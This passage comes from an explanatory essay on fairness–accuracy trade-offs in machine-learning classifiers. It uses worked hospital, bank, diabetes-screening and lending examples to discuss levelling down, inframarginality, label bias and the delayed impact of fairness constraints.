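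Many designers care about more than one of these columns. Suppose a designer minimises the average error plus w times the gap. The low-average rule is best if w is below 1/6, the worst-group rule if w is between 1/6 and about 1.06, and the equal-error rule if w is higher. The designer therefore picks the equal-error rule only if they value cutting the gap by one percentage point more than cutting the average error by one percentage point. Liang and colleagues show that varying the weights in simple formulas like this one traces the entire frontier.

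### The case for each aim

Among 1,000 patients, the low-average rule makes 190 mistakes, the worst-group rule 205 and the equal-error rule 300. A utilitarian counts every mistake equally, and so would choose the low-average rule. Switching to the worst-group rule would prevent 15 mistakes in B but add 30 in A. Someone who didn't know their own group, and thought both equally likely, would also have the lowest chance of a wrong decision under the low-average rule. But the utilitarian choice depends on the sizes of the groups. If A were less than a third of the population, the worst-group rule would have the lowest average error.

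The case for the worst-group rule is that B has the higher error under both of the rules that don't equalise errors, and 0.25 is the lowest error it can have. A's error rises to 0.16, which is still below B's. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) and *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) present training methods for this aim. The rule's weakness is that it puts no limit on how much A must give up for each gain to B. If lowering B's error by 0.01 meant raising A's by 0.10, a strict Rawlsian would still accept the trade, as long as A's error stayed below B's.

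Prioritarian and sufficientarian views fall in between. A prioritarian gives extra weight to the worse-off group, and would pick the worst-group rule if a mistake in B counted more than twice as much as one in A. A sufficientarian wants every group to reach an acceptable minimum. The low-average rule is good enough if the hospital tolerates an error of up to 0.29 in any group, but if it tolerates only 0.26, it needs the worst-group rule. Wilms and Heitz's theorem on group thresholds covers all of these aims.

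Some egalitarians object to the gap itself. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) cites Kuppler and colleagues, who see no obvious reason why some people should deserve a higher chance of a wrong prediction than others. Other egalitarians worry that large inequalities can make the worse-off servile or envious and the better-off arrogant, so that people no longer deal with each other as equal citizens. On this view, it may be acceptable to lose some accuracy in order to treat people equally.

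### Levelling down

The standard reply to egalitarians is the levelling-down objection, that making some people worse off is no improvement if nobody becomes better off. In a well-known example, Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools after a court ordered it to desegregate them. The Supreme Court upheld the closure in *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971).

Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that fairness methods often level down without anyone deciding they should. They imagine a system that misses more future lung cancers among Black patients than among white patients. The hospital can flag more Black patients as high-risk, which finds more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. Once it has flagged as many as it considers reasonable, it can still shrink the gap by moving some white patients from high-risk to low-risk. More white patients then go undiagnosed, and no Black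 patient benefits.

Methods that maximise accuracy under an equality constraint tend to raise one group's rate and lower the other's, because changing the least certain decisions in each group reduces accuracy the least. Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern in tests with two widely used toolkits, Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. Researchers usually report only the gap between the rates, which hides the drop in one group's rate.

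These tests don't show that the loss was pointless. One group gained in them, whereas both groups lose under the hospital's equal-error rule. Whether the better-off group's loss helps anyone depends on what the classifier distributes. The bank's four cells illustrate this:

| Requirement | Selection rates (A, B) | Loans | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70, 0.30 | 100 | 0.70 |
| Equal rates | 0.60, 0.60 | 120 | 0.66 |
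| At least 0.60 in each group | 0.70, 0.60 | 130 | 0.67 |
| Equal rates, with A's rate unchanged | 0.70, 0.70 | 140 | 0.64 |

B's members get the same decisions whether the rule requires equal rates of 0.60 or a minimum rate of 0.60. The only difference is that the equal-rates rule makes the bank refuse ten members of A with a score of 0.6, six of whom would repay. But if the bank had money for only 100 loans, every extra loan to B would mean one fewer for A. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept levelling down in some cases of this kind, such as moving money from men's to women's college sports when a college can't afford to fund both at the men's level.

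For other cases they propose minimum rate constraints, such as the minimum of 0.60 in the table. On the Adult census data, raising the required selection rate increased women's rate until it reached men's, and then both rose together. Lowering men's rate never helps meet the minimum. However, reaching the same degree of equality this way usually lowers accuracy more, as the last row of the table shows. Someone also has to decide what the minimum should be.

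Several other proposals also rule out levelling down. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* considers only Pareto-efficient rules, which matters when the worst-off group's error can't fall any further. If the hospital also had a rule with errors of 0.24 for A and 0.25 for the other group, the worse group would do as well as under the worst-group rule, but A would have more errors without any benefit to the other group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) keeps equality as the aim but adds a baseline for each group. If A's error may not exceed 0.20, for example, the hospital can narrow the gap by choosing the worst-group rule but can't choose the equal-error rule.

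Pareto-efficient fairness, from *What is Fair?*, compares each group with the best accuracy that any rule can give it. A group's shortfall is

1 − (its accuracy / its best possible accuracy)

Among Pareto-efficient rules, the designer picks the one that makes the groups' shortfalls from their best accuracy most equal. In an artificial example, strict equality gives both groups an accuracy of 0.60, while the Pareto-efficient choice gives them 0.71 and 0.63. In the hospital example, the designer would use the low-average rule with probability 5/8 and the worst-group rule with probability 3/8. Each group would then be 2.5 percent below its best accuracy, with error rates of about 0.12 in A and 0.27 in B.

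This standard treats each group's best possible accuracy as given, even if it is low because the data are poor. *What is Fair?* mentions a study of more than 4,000 emergency patients in which no symptom predicted a heart attack in white women. A classifier that did no better than a coin toss for these women could have no shortfall, although the hospital might be able to find better predictors.

Levelling down also happens in practice. Meta agreed in a settlement to deliver certain ads more evenly across groups. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that Meta's system reduced the disparities measured under the settlement but made ads more expensive, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities. The settlement doesn't require the total number of ad views to stay the same. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) found a similar problem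 in training. Adding a fairness penalty to a standard model produced Pareto-dominated models on employment data from the US census.

Some people defend levelling down as a temporary way to apply pressure. Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state settled whether same-sex couples could marry. Similarly, a developer could withhold an accurate model from a company's largest group of customers until it also works for everyone else. Mittelstadt and colleagues consider this a possible justification, but point out that a fairness constraint creates such pressure only if someone uses the poor performance to demand better data or more resources.

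### Equal error rates and unequal risks

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) criticise standards that limit the disparities a decision rule may produce, including equal selection rates and equal error rates. These rates depend on how risk is distributed within each group and on the decision maker's cut-off, so two groups can have different rates even if everyone with the same risk gets the same decision.

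Their main example is diabetes screening. If early treatment is worth 50 times as much as the test costs, testing is worthwhile for anyone with a risk above 2 percent. Using a cut-off of 1.5 percent, based on medical recommendations, Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated whom doctors would screen in a sample of about 15,000 US adults:

| | Asian Americans | White Americans |
|---|---|---|
| People with diabetes | 11% | 9% |
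| Screened | 81% | 69% |
| Screened among people without diabetes | 79% | 67% |

The rule fails both demographic parity and equality of false positive rates. To screen 75 percent of each group, doctors would have to raise the cut-off to 2.2 percent for Asian Americans and lower it to 1 percent for White Americans. Both groups would then be worse off, because an Asian American with a risk of 2 percent would miss a worthwhile test and a White American with a risk of 1.1 percent would get one that isn't worthwhile.

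Whether a cut-off is right depends on the people close to it, but an error rate also counts people far above and below it. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that for almost every combination of continuous risk distributions, the best rule has unequal selection rates and unequal false positive rates. The same conflict appears in the bank example, where one of the best rules under equalized odds rejects everyone in A with a score of 0.6 and accepts everyone in B with that score.

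Diabetes tests are unusual because there are enough for everyone and people broadly agree about their value. University places are scarce, and people disagree about how much diversity matters. Corbett-Davies and colleagues therefore model a college that values an applicant's chance of graduating, plus some additional amount if the applicant belongs to an under-represented group. Varying this amount traces a frontier between academic preparation and diversity.

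Corbett-Davies and colleagues then consider a version of equalized odds that compares applicants who would graduate if admitted. For almost every population their theorems cover, a policy that meets this standard is off the frontier, so the college could admit a class that is both more diverse and better prepared. A policy on the frontier can sometimes meet demographic parity or equal false positive rates, which impose fewer conditions. Their argument therefore allows for favouring a disadvantaged group. They want decision makers to choose the balance openly, as legislators do, and cite surveys that asked Americans how algorithms that allocate government benefits should weigh competing goals.

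Critics of a single cut-off reply that the risk distributions may result from injustice. If B's members have lower scores because employers paid them less or schools taught them worse, treating equal scores equally passes that disadvantage on. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that unequal treatment may then be necessary to remove an entrenched advantage. They consider demographic parity suitable for hiring, lending and education when past data probably reflect prejudice and people disagree about what the correct decisions would have been.

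Corbett-Davies and colleagues themselves show that a single cut-off can also hide discrimination in the scores. Suppose Black and white applicants from the same postal district default equally often, but Black applicants tend to live in districts with more defaults. A bank that wants to exclude Black applicants can score people by district alone, ignoring its other information about them. Its scores are calibrated and its cut-off is the same for everyone, yet it rejects many creditworthy Black applicants.

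But even if the difference in risk is unjust, equalising error rates may not be the remedy. In the diabetes example, it would mean fewer tests for the group with more disease. The reply is stronger for loans and university places, because these can improve people's later prospects. In those cases, a disadvantaged group benefits from a larger share of the opportunities, and a designer can aim for that directly.

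### If the recorded labels are wrong

Every frontier in the earlier sections measures accuracy against recorded labels, which may differ from what the designer wants to predict. Corbett-Davies and colleagues call this mismatch label bias. For example, courts want to know who will commit a crime, but their data show only arrests and convictions. If the police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, people there are more likely to have a record for the same behaviour.

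Label bias can make a trade-off look worse than it is. Suppose the bank's records wrongly list one in five of B's actual repayers as defaulters, regardless of their features. B's true scores are then 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 instead of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Accepting B's third cell lowers measured overall accuracy from 0.70 to 0.67, but half the people in that cell would repay, so true accuracy does not change. The bank could close most of its gap in selection rates without lowering true accuracy, but it could not learn this from its own data.

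In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) ran simulations in which they controlled the bias in the labels. When they measured accuracy against the unbiased labels, the conflict between fairness and accuracy disappeared, and sometimes the two improved together. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2020) proved that, under several models of bias, training on the biased data with an equal-opportunity constraint produces the classifier that is most accurate on the true data.

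The bank's example suggests why equal opportunity is a good choice here. The label errors affect B's repayers at random, so those still recorded as repayers are a representative sample of all B's repayers. The original rule therefore has a TPR of 0.50 in B on both the recorded labels (20 of 40) and the true ones (25 of 50). Its FPR in B is 0.17 on the recorded labels but 0.10 on the true ones. So a constraint on TPRs is still reliable when labels are biased in this way, but a constraint on FPRs is not.

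Errors in the other direction make the loss in accuracy look smaller than it is. If the records wrongly list one in five of B's defaulters as repayers, only a quarter of B's third cell would really repay. Accepting that cell then lowers true accuracy from 0.75 to 0.675, a much larger loss than the one calculated from the records. A designer who suspects biased labels therefore needs evidence about the direction of the bias before concluding that a constraint reduces accuracy only slightly.

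### If acceptance harms the accepted

A higher selection rate helps a group only if acceptance benefits the people accepted. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, by Liu, Dean and colleagues, does not assume that loans always benefit the people who receive them. In its model, a borrower's credit score rises if they repay and falls if they default, so the lending policy affects a group's average score.

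Suppose repaying adds 75 points and defaulting removes 150. A loan then raises a borrower's expected score only if their chance of repaying is above 2/3. In the bank's example, the expected change is +30 points for someone in the 0.8 cell, −15 in the 0.6 cell, −60 in the 0.4 cell and −105 in the 0.2 cell. Averaged over all 100 members of B, including those who get no loan, the effects are:

| B's selection rate | Cells accepted in B | Average change in B's credit scores |
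|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.8 | +3 |
| 0.30 | 0.8 and 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.40 | As above, and a third of the 0.4 cell | −6 |
| 0.60 | 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 | −18 |
| 0.70 | As above, and a quarter of the 0.2 cell | −28.5 |

The unconstrained bank leaves B's average score unchanged, and every rule that narrows the gap by lending more to B lowers that score. Levelling up lowers it the most, because 18 of the 30 extra borrowers in the 0.4 cell would default. Liu and colleagues prove that demographic parity and equal opportunity can both harm the group they are supposed to help in cases where an unconstrained lender would not, though in other cases they help it. The constraints do better when the lender underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores, since some of the extra loans then go to people who are likely to repay.

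A designer could instead compare the benefit each group receives. Equalising average benefits can lead to the upper-bound thresholds described earlier, which reject some of A's best applicants. Maximising B's benefit avoids that, but if the bank cared only about B's average credit score, it would lend only to the 0.8 cell within B, and 12 people in the 0.6 cell who would have repaid would lose their loans.
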